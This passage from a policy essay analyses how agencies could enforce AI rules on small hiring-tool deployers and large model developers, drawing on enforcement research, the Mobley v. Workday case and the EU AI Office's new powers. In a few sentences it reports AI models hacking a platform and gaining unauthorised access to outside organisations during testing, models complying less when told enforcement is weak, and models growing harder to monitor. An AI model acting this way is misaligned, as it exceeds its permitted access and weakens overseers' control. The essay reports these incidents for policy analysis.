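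The reaction also depended on unions. A release led to 1.8 fewer violations at workplaces within 10 km in areas where unions were relatively common, but had no effect where they were less common. There was a similar difference between states without "right-to-work" laws and states with them. These laws weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues. Johnson concludes that employers improved safety to avoid costly responses from their workers, who could use bad publicity to demand better conditions. Areas with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so the role of unions is less certain than the main result.

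Small newspapers were more likely to cover a press release, and releases had a larger effect where the main newspaper was small. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), notes that the decline of unions and local newspapers might make press releases less effective.

### Inspections and fines as news

Without publicity, other companies may not notice an inspection. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) used OSHA's inspection lottery to study workplaces that inspectors had not visited. Each inspection reduced injuries at the same company's other sites by 2.2% over the next four years, and by 7.7% at the company's other sites in the same region. The effect on other companies was too small to detect, even within the same zip code and industry.

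These sites generally had at least 40 employees and belonged to companies with several locations. An AI agency could expect a similar effect in a retail chain that uses one hiring tool in all its shops. The 20-person firm has no other sites, so others would learn from its inspection only if they heard about it.

In the paper industry, fines affected competitors much more. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution at 217 large US pulp and paper mills. Regulators imposed only 24 fines on them between 1988 and 1996, averaging $48,000. In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% at mills across the same state. In the second year it was still 27% lower. The fined mill improved little more than the others, which suggests that all of them had come to see the regulator as tougher.

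The size of the fine mattered less. Shimshack and Ward estimate that doubling it would lower violations by only about another 7%. This is encouraging for AI laws that cap fines for small firms, since even a modest fine could serve as a warning to other firms.

But the mills had to report their own emissions every month, so the regulator usually knew about violations. The mills were mainly unsure whether it would punish them, and they learned a lot about that from a single fine. A small deployer's best protection is that nobody knows it uses a hiring tool. If the agency fines a competitor, the owner learns that it does impose fines, but can still reasonably expect to escape notice. Each regulator also had only about nine mills, and each mill was inspected about once a year on average. News of a fine would spread much more slowly among thousands of offices that have never seen an inspector.

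This may also be why the two studies favour different explanations. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year, so employers who read about a penalty against another firm have little reason to expect a visit. AI agencies will also inspect only a small share of firms, and the effect of their publicity will probably depend more on how the public reacts than on firms' fear of the agency.

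### Warning letters

A letter can reach an owner who never reads about enforcement. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) tested letters from the tax authority on 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in Uruguay. Some firms received only general information, while others were also told about audits and penalties. The second group paid roughly 6% more value-added tax over the following year.

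The firms do not seem to have responded by calculating an expected penalty. The letters quoted different audit odds to similar firms, and the researchers found no clear sign that higher odds led to higher payments. In another part of the trial, the authority told some firms they had a 25% chance of an audit in the next year and others that they had a 50% chance. Under the expected-penalty model, the second group should have paid noticeably more, but the two groups paid about the same.

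Firms also tended to overestimate the odds of an audit before the letters arrived. Learning the true, lower figure should have led many of them to pay less, yet payments rose. Bergolo and colleagues compare audits to scarecrows, which frighten birds but cannot hurt them.

The Norwegian importers, by contrast, did not respond detectably to a letter announcing more audits. That trial was much smaller and could have missed a modest effect. The importers also had a harder task, because a firm can pay more tax as soon as it decides to, but an importer has to find out which chemicals are in its toys. An AI deployer can likewise post a notice as soon as it decides to, but setting up proper human review takes further work, as checking toys does.

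An AI agency would have to write to many firms that use no covered tool, whereas a tax authority knows which firms owe tax. Austria's TV licence agency had a similar problem, because it didn't know which households owned a television. In 2013, the economists Gerlinde Fellner, Rupert Sausgruber and Christian Traxler reported on an experiment in which letters to people who seemed to be avoiding the fee led many more of them to register. Stressing the risk of detection increased the effect, but appeals to morality did not.

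### Letters to AI deployers

These results suggest sending short letters about duties that cost firms little to meet. A letter could state that any employer using software to rank applicants must tell them, include the wording of a notice, and announce that the agency will check some careers pages in three months. At $2 each, 10,000 letters would cost $20,000. If they persuaded an extra 3% of recipients to post the notice, the agency would pay about $67 for each additional firm. OSHA's inspections cost about $3,400 each, though they deal with much harder problems.

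The letter probably shouldn't mention a 1% chance of inspection. Uruguay's firms hardly responded to the exact odds, but those odds were well above 1% for most of them. Some owners will also paste the letter into an AI agent, and several of the models that Okamoto and colleagues tested complied less when given information that enforcement was weak. Leaving out the odds is reasonable, but claiming that inspections are likely when they aren't would be dishonest and would damage the agency's credibility once owners talked to each other.

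The effect of a letter may not last. Armenak Antinyan and Zareh Asatryan combined the results of many experiments with tax letters and found that the effects were weaker in the long run. An owner who gets the same letter three years in a row and never hears of an inspection will probably ignore the fourth. The agency could keep the threat believable by checking a sample of careers pages after each mailing and following up with firms that still have no notice.

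The agency should also choose at random which firms get the first letters, so that it can tell whether the letters work. If 5% of employers would post a notice without a letter and 8% would after getting one, the agency would need to check the careers pages of about 1,060 firms that got a letter and 1,060 that didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It wouldn't need to know which firms the law covers, and null compliance wouldn't distort the comparison, because covered firms should be equally common in both groups. Checking the same pages a year later would show whether the effect had faded.

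### Who would hear about a fine

Small deployers may not follow enforcement news. Johnson's 2017 draft cites a survey of 233 manufacturing firms. Those that could recall more penalties against other firms were more likely to have taken action on the environment, but this may be because firms that care about the environment remember such cases better. Law firms write about AI enforcement for their clients, which doesn't help an owner who has no lawyer.

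The press also prefers famous names. In June 2023, the UK government named 202 employers that had failed to pay the minimum wage, and the headlines focused on WH Smith, Marks & Spencer and Argos. The owner of a small firm may see a case against a national retailer as irrelevant. If Johnson's result about sectors applies here, a fine for a dental practice would influence other dentists but not the accountants next door who use the same hiring tool.

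Trade associations could help because they write to firms in one sector, and a dentist may pay more attention to a case about another dentist. But many very small firms don't belong to one. Payroll companies and accountants would reach more of them. The company that sells the hiring software could reach the firms that use it and show them a message as they post a job, but it may be reluctant to tell customers that one of its features could get them fined.

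Even if the news reaches other owners, they may have little reason to fear the public's reaction. A worker in a dangerous factory is there every day and can complain, join a union or quit. The 149 applicants whom the 20-person firm rejected have already gone elsewhere. Future applicants could avoid an employer with a bad reputation, but people who need a job can't always do that.

Publicity could work better against firms that use software to monitor staff, because the people affected still work there and may have a union or works council. It could also work against recruitment agencies. An agency with five staff might depend on one large client, whose lawyers would not like to see the agency in the news.

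### Naming a firm by mistake

Bad publicity can add to the penalty when the law caps the fine. In the EU example, the capped fine of €60,000 deters the firm only if the chance of detection is above about 17%. If being named would also cost the firm €40,000 in lost business, the threshold falls to 10%. But an agency can't control how much business a firm loses. One firm may lose nothing because no newspaper picks up the story, while another with the same violation loses its main client.

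OSHA's $40,000 cutoff largely protected small employers from publicity. At the 2025 penalty rates, the 20-person firm would pay at most $4,965 for a serious violation, so it would need nine of them to reach the cutoff. An agency enforcing AI rules that wanted to name small deployers would have to set a much lower cutoff, and would then name many firms for fairly minor mistakes.

Some of those firms would have done nothing wrong, because a missing notice isn't always a violation. If an agency named firms based on a website scan like the one in the earlier example, 72% of the firms named would be wrongly accused. Even if proper investigations had an error rate of only 5%, some firms would still be wrongly named. A large company can publicise a correction, but an accusation against a small firm may stay at the top of its search results for years.

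An agency could publish cases without naming the firms. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, does this under its simplified procedure for minor cases, which has fines of up to €20,000, by publishing summaries of what the firms did wrong. Other small agencies that read "a recruitment agency with 12 staff paid €8,000 for sending no notices" would learn that the regulator fines firms like them. An anonymous summary would probably deter them less than one that named the firm, since Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared being in the news themselves.

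For most small deployers, publishing summaries without firms' names still seems better, because the benefit of naming them is uncertain and a mistake could ruin an innocent firm. The agency could name only firms that broke the rules deliberately or again after a warning, and only once the time for an appeal has passed.

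## Working through vendors and outside auditors

A 20-person firm probably runs its hiring tool on the default settings. If those settings don't send applicants the required notice, the vendor could correct the violation for most of its customers with one update. An agency that gets the vendor to make this change doesn't need to find those customers.

### When one vendor can fix many deployers

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the standard account of this strategy in 1986. A gatekeeper is a private party that can prevent someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant does by declining to sign false accounts. Kraakman argued that the law should make gatekeepers liable only if penalties can't deter the wrongdoers themselves and the gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in. The gatekeepers must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable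 cost and stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have.

A small deployer with few assets and a 1% chance of detection has little to fear from a fine. Vendors also have little reason to step in, because customers may dislike software with frequent legal reminders. Yet a vendor could easily block job postings that lack a required notice. Customers could then move to a less strict vendor, so the agency would have to hold all vendors to the same rule.

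Suppose a tool has 250 customers and 60% of them send no notices because the setting is off by default. Inspecting 20 customers would find about 12 violations. If an investigation took the same staff time and led the vendor to turn the setting on by default, it could correct up to 150. Vendors are also few enough to check regularly. An agency that examined ten of 40 vendors a year would give each a 25% chance of being examined that year.

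The economist David Weil, who ran the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division from 2014 to 2017, made a similar argument about labour law. He argued that inspectors who visit small employers one at a time should also pressure the large companies at the top of the supply chain, whose prices and standards affect how the small employers behave.

The best evidence comes from the clothing industry. In the 1990s the division began to rely heavily on a 1938 rule on "hot goods", which lets it block shipments of goods made by illegally underpaid workers. Retailers wanted quick deliveries, so even a short delay could cost a clothing brand more than the unpaid wages. To get their goods released, brands agreed to monitor the small sewing shops that worked for them. Weil studied inspections of randomly chosen shops in Southern California and found markedly fewer minimum wage violations where brands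 monitored closely, for example by checking payrolls and visiting unannounced. But brands chose their own shops, so those that monitored closely may have picked better shops to begin with.

A software vendor has less power over its customers than a clothing brand has over a sewing shop, because the brand pays the shop and can drop it, whereas the deployer pays the vendor. Vendors will therefore be more willing to fix their own products than to police their customers. An agency should go to the vendor when the fault lies in the product, the vendor can fix it for everyone, and the law can reach the vendor.

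### When the vendor can't fix it

A software update cannot make the manager of the 20-person firm read applications properly. The software can require a click on "reviewed" before it sends a rejection, but a manager in a hurry will click 149 times without reading. The vendor could record how long each application stayed open, which would help an inspector, but customers may not want to pay for a product that collects evidence against them.

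A vendor may also not know that its product is being used for hiring. If a firm pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking, the chatbot's developer has supplied no instructions for hiring. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become its legal provider, with duties that a firm of 20 people cannot meet. Colorado's definition of a developer excludes companies that have no actual knowledge that their products are used in covered decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In both cases the agency has to deal with the deployer.

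Cases are hardest when the product and its use together cause the harm. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women on a scale from 0 to 100, and each employer chooses its own cut-off.

| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 54 | 0.9 |
| 80 | 20 | 12 | 0.6 |

The same software passes the four-fifths rule at an employer that sets the cut-off score at 50 and fails it at one that sets it at 80. Because the result depends on both the vendor's scores and the employer's cut-off, each company can blame the other for a failure.

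*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes how this happens across chains of suppliers. A hiring system may combine one company's CV reader with another's ranking model and an employer's own settings. Each part can look unbiased when tested alone even though the combined system discriminates. If someone detects discrimination, no company sees enough of the system to identify the cause. Even a known cause may go uncorrected, because the employer is legally responsible but only the vendor can change the model, and the vendor can't change the employer's settings. The suppliers may also have used different definitions of fairness, and a system generally can't satisfy all the common definitions at once.

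Sharma and Molamohammadi base this on a review of research and legal texts, so they don't show how often it happens. Their argument fits a large employer that assembles its own system better than a 20-person firm that subscribes to a finished product. The small firm's vendor usually hosts the software and can see every score and cut-off, but the vendor may lack data on applicants' race or age, or the legal right to use that data for testing.

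Some of their remedies would help an agency directly, such as logging which version of the software scored each applicant, what cut-off applied and who overrode the result. Contracts should also specify who fixes a biased model, who fixes a bad setting, how quickly and at whose expense. A small firm can't negotiate such terms with a large vendor, so the law or a standard contract would need to supply them.

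### How audits change a vendor's choices

A vendor that could fix its product may still prefer to only look compliant. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model this as a sequence of choices. The vendor first decides how open to make its product to outside checks and how much to spend on mitigation, meaning work that actually reduces harm. The deployer then decides whether to buy the product and how closely to monitor it. The regulator makes no choices because the model treats the size of penalties and the capacity for independent audits as given.

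If θ is the chance of harm without mitigation and e is the amount of mitigation, the chance of harm is θ − e. The vendor's expected penalty is

λF × (θ − e) × (p + Δ)

Here λF sets the size of penalties, and p is the chance that the vendor's openness and the deployer's monitoring produce usable evidence. Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits.

The vendor offers only as much openness as buyers or certifiers demand, because more openness makes evidence easier to find. The deployer monitors because evidence helps it recover losses from the vendor. If switching to another product is expensive, the deployer's threat to leave is weak, so evidence is worth less to it and it monitors less. The vendor anticipates this and spends less on mitigation. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the vendor meets every visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than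 would be best for society.

Their worked example starts with a 60% chance of harm if the vendor does nothing.

| Setting | Switching cost | Audit capacity (Δ) | Monitoring | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive to switch, no audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Cheaper to switch, no audits | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Cheaper to switch, with audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

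The last row changes two things from the first, but audits alone would be enough, because in this example the vendor removes all of the harm once Δ reaches about 0.42, whatever the switching cost. Solving the model's equations for a Δ of only 0.2, with the switching cost still at 9, gives a 19% chance of harm, which is a larger improvement than cheaper switching achieves. Audits are so effective here because neither the vendor's secrecy nor the deployer's lack of interest can weaken them. They still depend on penalties, since Δ has no effect if λF is zero.

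The numbers are illustrative. Δ is an index, so 0.42 doesn't mean auditing 42% of vendors, and no real product reaches zero harm. The model also has a single vendor and no competitors. Switching costs may not be the main problem for the 20-person firm, because it can cancel a monthly subscription. The firm monitors little because 150 applicants are too few to reveal bias and nobody on its staff could do the analysis. Burnat and Davidson expect audit rights to matter most where deployers have little exposure or skill of this kind, which supports auditing the vendors that serve small firms.

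They also find that incident reports can replace some of the evidence that vendors control, but only if the regulator receives complete reports and penalties follow. Audits look more promising for hiring tools, because rejected applicants rarely know enough to report anything.

### What developers must give deployers

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to supply instructions covering its intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight measures and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The developer must also build in automatic logging and explain how to use the logs. A developer with reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it and inform deployers. These duties would give the 20-person firm most of what it needs for its own oversight and record-keeping, but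 they don't apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

The Act applies to developers outside the EU that sell there, and those with high-risk systems must appoint a representative inside the EU. An authority can demand a developer's technical documents and order it to fix or withdraw the product, which protects job applicants at every company that uses it. However, developers of hiring tools can generally certify their own compliance, so the instructions could look complete even though nobody independent has tested the claims in them.

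Rejected applicants will not put much pressure on vendors through European liability law either. As Burnat and Davidson note, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but a claimant must prove a defect, damage that the directive covers, and a causal link between the two. Losing a chance at a job is unlikely to count as such damage.

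Colorado requires less technical detail but links it more directly to what the deployer must tell applicants. Developers must provide documentation on uses, data and limitations, along with any other information that deployers reasonably need for their notices and explanations. They must also report material updates within a reasonable time. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that deployers don't have to disclose trade secrets, source code or model weights. The deployer could therefore tell an applicant that the score reflected work experience and qualifications without knowing how the model weighed them.

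The duty is weakest where the developer knows little. The developer must describe training data "to the extent known" and disclose "known" limitations, so one that never tested for racial bias may have nothing to disclose. Requiring developers to run a basic test, or to state plainly that they ran none, would close much of this gap.

Colorado also divides liability between the vendor and its customer when an applicant sues for discrimination under state law. If a court awards $100,000 and finds the vendor 70% at fault, the vendor's share is $70,000. Contract terms that make one party liable for the other's discrimination are void, which protects small customers that have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

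A developer is generally not liable when a customer uses the tool outside its documented purpose. A vendor could write "do not use scores to reject applicants" in its manual and still sell software with a button that rejects everyone below a chosen score. The attorney general should compare the manual with the product and give little weight to warnings that the product's design contradicts.

The 60-day right to cure also applies to developers. It may do more good with them than with deployers, because a vendor that fixes a faulty default fixes it for all its customers.

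### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether discrimination law applies directly to vendors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its platform. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Federal employment laws count an employer's agents as employers. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, like rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Lin also described a vendor that secretly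 screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. If only employers could be liable, it seems nobody would be liable for this intentional discrimination, because the employers wouldn't know about it.

The order dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated intentionally or acted as an employment agency. It allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed, meaning claims that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. The ruling addressed only what Mobley alleged, and no court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

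Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported letting Mobley's case continue at that stage. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private plaintiffs and states must now do most of the disparate impact enforcement.

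Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). In June the judge let the California claims proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). In July the judge refused to allow an immediate appeal of the age ruling (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

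The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the court provisionally let people over 40 join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for broader classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

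Workday mainly argues that it made none of the decisions. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. The company also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

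That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Plaintiffs cite testimony, reported in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), that Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024. More than nine in ten applications therefore end without an offer, so rejection or silence is normal with or without AI. A useful comparison would test whether older applicants did worse than younger ones at employers that had the features on. The plaintiffs' expert did not attempt this because the data contained no ages.

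If the plaintiffs win, vendors will have a strong reason to test their tools. If Workday wins because employers make the decisions, responsibility moves back to thousands of deployers that know much less about the software. Small employers may fall outside the case law either way, because the federal laws generally cover employers with at least 15 employees, or 20 for age discrimination, and a vendor is liable as the agent of an employer that meets the threshold.

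### Auditors the firm chooses and pays

Agencies can also have private auditors check tools, as New York City does with its bias audits. The city's rules bar auditors who helped develop or use the tool or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same auditor the next year.

In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how this arrangement affects audits. Gujarat already required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the readings that auditors reported were just below the limit.

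For two years, the researchers changed the audit system at about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians soon repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a practice called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Many of these auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so incentives seem to explain the difference better than skill or character. Pollution at the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. Doubling inspections in the same state had no such clear effect.

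The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or back-checks had the largest effect. Other research suggests that who pays matters by itself. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when its customer did. Auditors also reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before.

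Competition for clients can make this worse. Toffel and others examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more local competitors passed cars more often. A garage that failed a car was also more likely to lose the customer if another garage was nearby. Most garages are small businesses with small customers, so they resemble a market for cheap AI audits more closely than chemical plants do.

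### What this means for bias audits

Bias auditors have less reason to invent a number than Gujarat's auditors did, because New York sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can still get a better result, for example by choosing an auditor that accepts convenient test data or defines the tool narrowly. It can also withhold a bad report, as some auditors say their clients have done. Assigning auditors at random would stop employers from choosing their own auditor but not from withholding reports, so auditors should also send every report directly to the agency.

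A central scheme could audit each tool once instead of auditing every employer. Suppose 10,000 deployers use 40 tools and a thorough audit costs $50,000. Auditing every tool would cost $2 million, and having a second auditor repeat eight of the audits would add $400,000. The total is $240 per deployer a year, which the agency could collect from vendors as a fee. Pooling the records of many customers would also give auditors enough applicants to detect bias. They could then calculate the impact ratio at each customer's cut-off and find employers like those in the earlier example that set it at 80.

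Back-checks deter lenient audits only if auditors are penalised when caught. If a lenient report earns an auditor $20,000 in future business and the agency repeats one audit in five, the auditor has to lose more than $100,000 when it is caught, for example by losing its licence. Assigning auditors at random lowers that figure sharply, because a grateful client can't choose to rehire the auditor, though it could still offer a bribe.

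Repeating an audit is also harder for software than for a chimney, because a vendor may update its model between the two tests. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that vendors may not keep old versions. The agency would have to require vendors to store each version they release, along with records of who used it and at what settings. Otherwise, an auditor whose result doesn't match the second test could blame an update.

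## How enforcement differs for a few large developers

There are few enough large developers that an agency could list them on a single page, even if it has no list of its small deployers. The European Commission wrote to more than 30 companies when it first used its new powers over general-purpose AI models in August 2026. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks.

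| | Small deployers | Large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the EU | Hundreds of thousands | A few dozen |
| Visibility | No list, and outsiders can rarely see the AI use | Public names, products and headquarters |
| Ability to pay | Often less than the fine needed to deter them | Up to billions of euros |
| Legal resources | Usually no lawyer on staff | In-house lawyers and outside law firms |
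| Contact with the agency | Perhaps never | Every few weeks or more |
| People one violation can affect | Tens or hundreds | Possibly millions |

A developer's lawsuit can also protect other firms. The 20-person firm could hardly afford to fight a fine in court, but xAI's lawsuit led to a freeze on enforcement of Colorado's law for everyone the law covers.

A developer's mistakes can harm people who never used its product. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked a popular platform for programmers during security testing. That same month, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

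### Why more inspections add little

A few dozen officials can follow every large developer all year, so these companies can't count on escaping attention as small deployers can. But an agency can still miss a violation or leave it unpunished, because it has to obtain the evidence, understand it and be willing to impose a penalty.

Suppose the agency is certain to be watching, has a 50% chance of obtaining the evidence of a violation and a 40% chance of understanding it, and then imposes a serious fine in a quarter of cases. The developer's chance of paying is

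1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5%

For a company with €20 billion in turnover, a 3% fine is €600 million, so the expected penalty is €30 million. A company that considered only money would skip any safety work that cost more than that. Extra visits can't raise the first number, which is already 1, but doubling any of the other three would double the expected penalty.

### Getting the information

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, has had enforcement powers since 2 August. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that build on one another: the office can demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and order changes. In the most extreme case, it can take the model off the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

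A developer also risks a fine if it refuses access to a model or gives a false or incomplete answer (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen gives a single maximum fine for all these violations, so model developers have less to gain from lying than small deployers, whose maximum fine for lying is lower than for other violations.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August. Two days later, a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission gave the same number on 1 September but did not name the companies.

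Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 developers had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules, while some of the most advanced got questions about security. The European Commission asked these developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, and how much access they give outside evaluators. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

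According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about their incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office has also set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This should work better at large developers than at small deployers, because a developer with thousands of staff can't easily guess who reported it.

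Even complete information may not prove a violation. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it may not cover OpenAI's escaped models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about the EU's investigation of the two companies. If the exemption covers these incidents, closer monitoring won't help, and the EU would have to change the law.

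### Staff who can check the answers

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had earlier told the European Parliament that over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff worked in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on…*). The two figures may describe the same unit at different times. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the safety and compliance units at 71, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

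Thirty-six people for 30-odd companies is about one each, which is generous by the standards of other inspectorates. OSHA, for example, has had more than 4,000 worksites per inspector. But these officials have to judge claims that only a specialist can check. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed to break into a protected computer. If the model can do so in 5% of attempts, a test with one attempt will miss this 95% of the time, while a test with 50 attempts will catch it about 92% of the time. An official who doesn't know to ask how many attempts the developer made could accept a test that was too small to show much.

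Civil society groups and researchers make a similar complaint in an open letter, which Uuk's November newsletter summarises. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including those about computing power and test results.

Hiring people who can do this is hard. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute began with £100 million, over double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and that at least two of the office's staff left to join the institute in one year. The office can get some expertise from outside. It has a panel of 60 independent scientists, and by September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen.

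### Will the Commission use its largest penalties?

Large developers rarely lack the assets to pay a fine. Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission may never impose a fine that large.

The Commission's record with large platforms suggests that it acts cautiously. It opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. After the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. A developer may reasonably expect the Commission to weigh such threats before it fines another American company. If the company in the earlier example expected a fine of at most €50 million instead of €600 million, its expected penalty would fall from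 €30 million to at most €2.5 million.

A recall, which a Commission spokesman mentioned in September as an option for extreme cases, has the opposite problem. It would hurt any large developer, but it would also take the model away from every European business that relies on it, including small deployers that did nothing wrong. Smaller measures are more credible. The Commission could restrict one risky feature, or accept a developer's promise to reduce a systemic risk and make it legally binding. Christoph warns that if the office accepted vague promises, developers would learn that it wants to avoid confrontation.

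Daily fines are another option. A US Senate bill would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A year-long violation could cost about $91 million, which is less than 0.5% of turnover for a company with $20 billion. This fine is far below the EU's maximum, but regulators may be more willing to impose it.

### Close contact and leniency

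Frequent contact helps officials understand a company, but it can also make them lenient. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often gain control of the agencies that regulate them, a problem known as regulatory capture. Officials may hope for a job in the industry, depend on its explanations or come to share its view of what is reasonable. An inspector who meets a 20-person firm once is unlikely to be influenced in these ways.

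US federal and state regulators take turns examining many of the same banks, so their strictness can be compared. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found in 2014 that federal regulators lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state regulators did. The researchers linked the state regulators' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to a lack of resources. They found no sign that state regulators were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

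The AI Office has the same two weaknesses. It has few staff, and the New York Times found that fears about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation. It has also relied on informal contact with some of the companies that matter most. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every developer received the August request for information, because the Commission already had a close dialogue with some of them. Sending formal demands first to companies that ignore informal ones makes sense, but outsiders can't tell whether a company in private talks is getting stricter or more lenient supervision.

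The Commission could reduce the risk by rotating the officials assigned to each company and publishing what the company has promised. It could also have a second team review decisions to drop a case.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The Commission asked about outside evaluators in August. These evaluators could supply much of what the AI Office lacks if developers let them work inside the company. Skilled evaluators could check technical claims and watch how a company works between formal requests. An evaluator with access to several developers could also compare them, as far as its agreements allowed.

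Control over publication would matter a great deal, because a developer that could delay a critical report could release its model before anyone outside had read the findings.

Banking has a similar arrangement in resident examiners, who work full time inside a large bank. But these examiners are government officials, and the bank can't refuse to admit them or negotiate what they look at. A private evaluator would need the developer's permission and couldn't fine anyone. The experiment with auditors in Gujarat gives reason to worry about letting developers choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that expects to lose access if its report is harsh might soften the report, even if nobody asks it to.

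Public employment alone doesn't prevent regulatory capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it supervised banks. Beim found that its staff deferred too much to the banks, and one interviewee described capture setting in within weeks.

A regulator could reduce these risks by choosing the evaluators itself and guaranteeing their access for several years. It should also receive their reports without redactions. Confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold details from the agency that enforces the law, even if some should be kept from competitors or hackers.

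### Where the next euro should go

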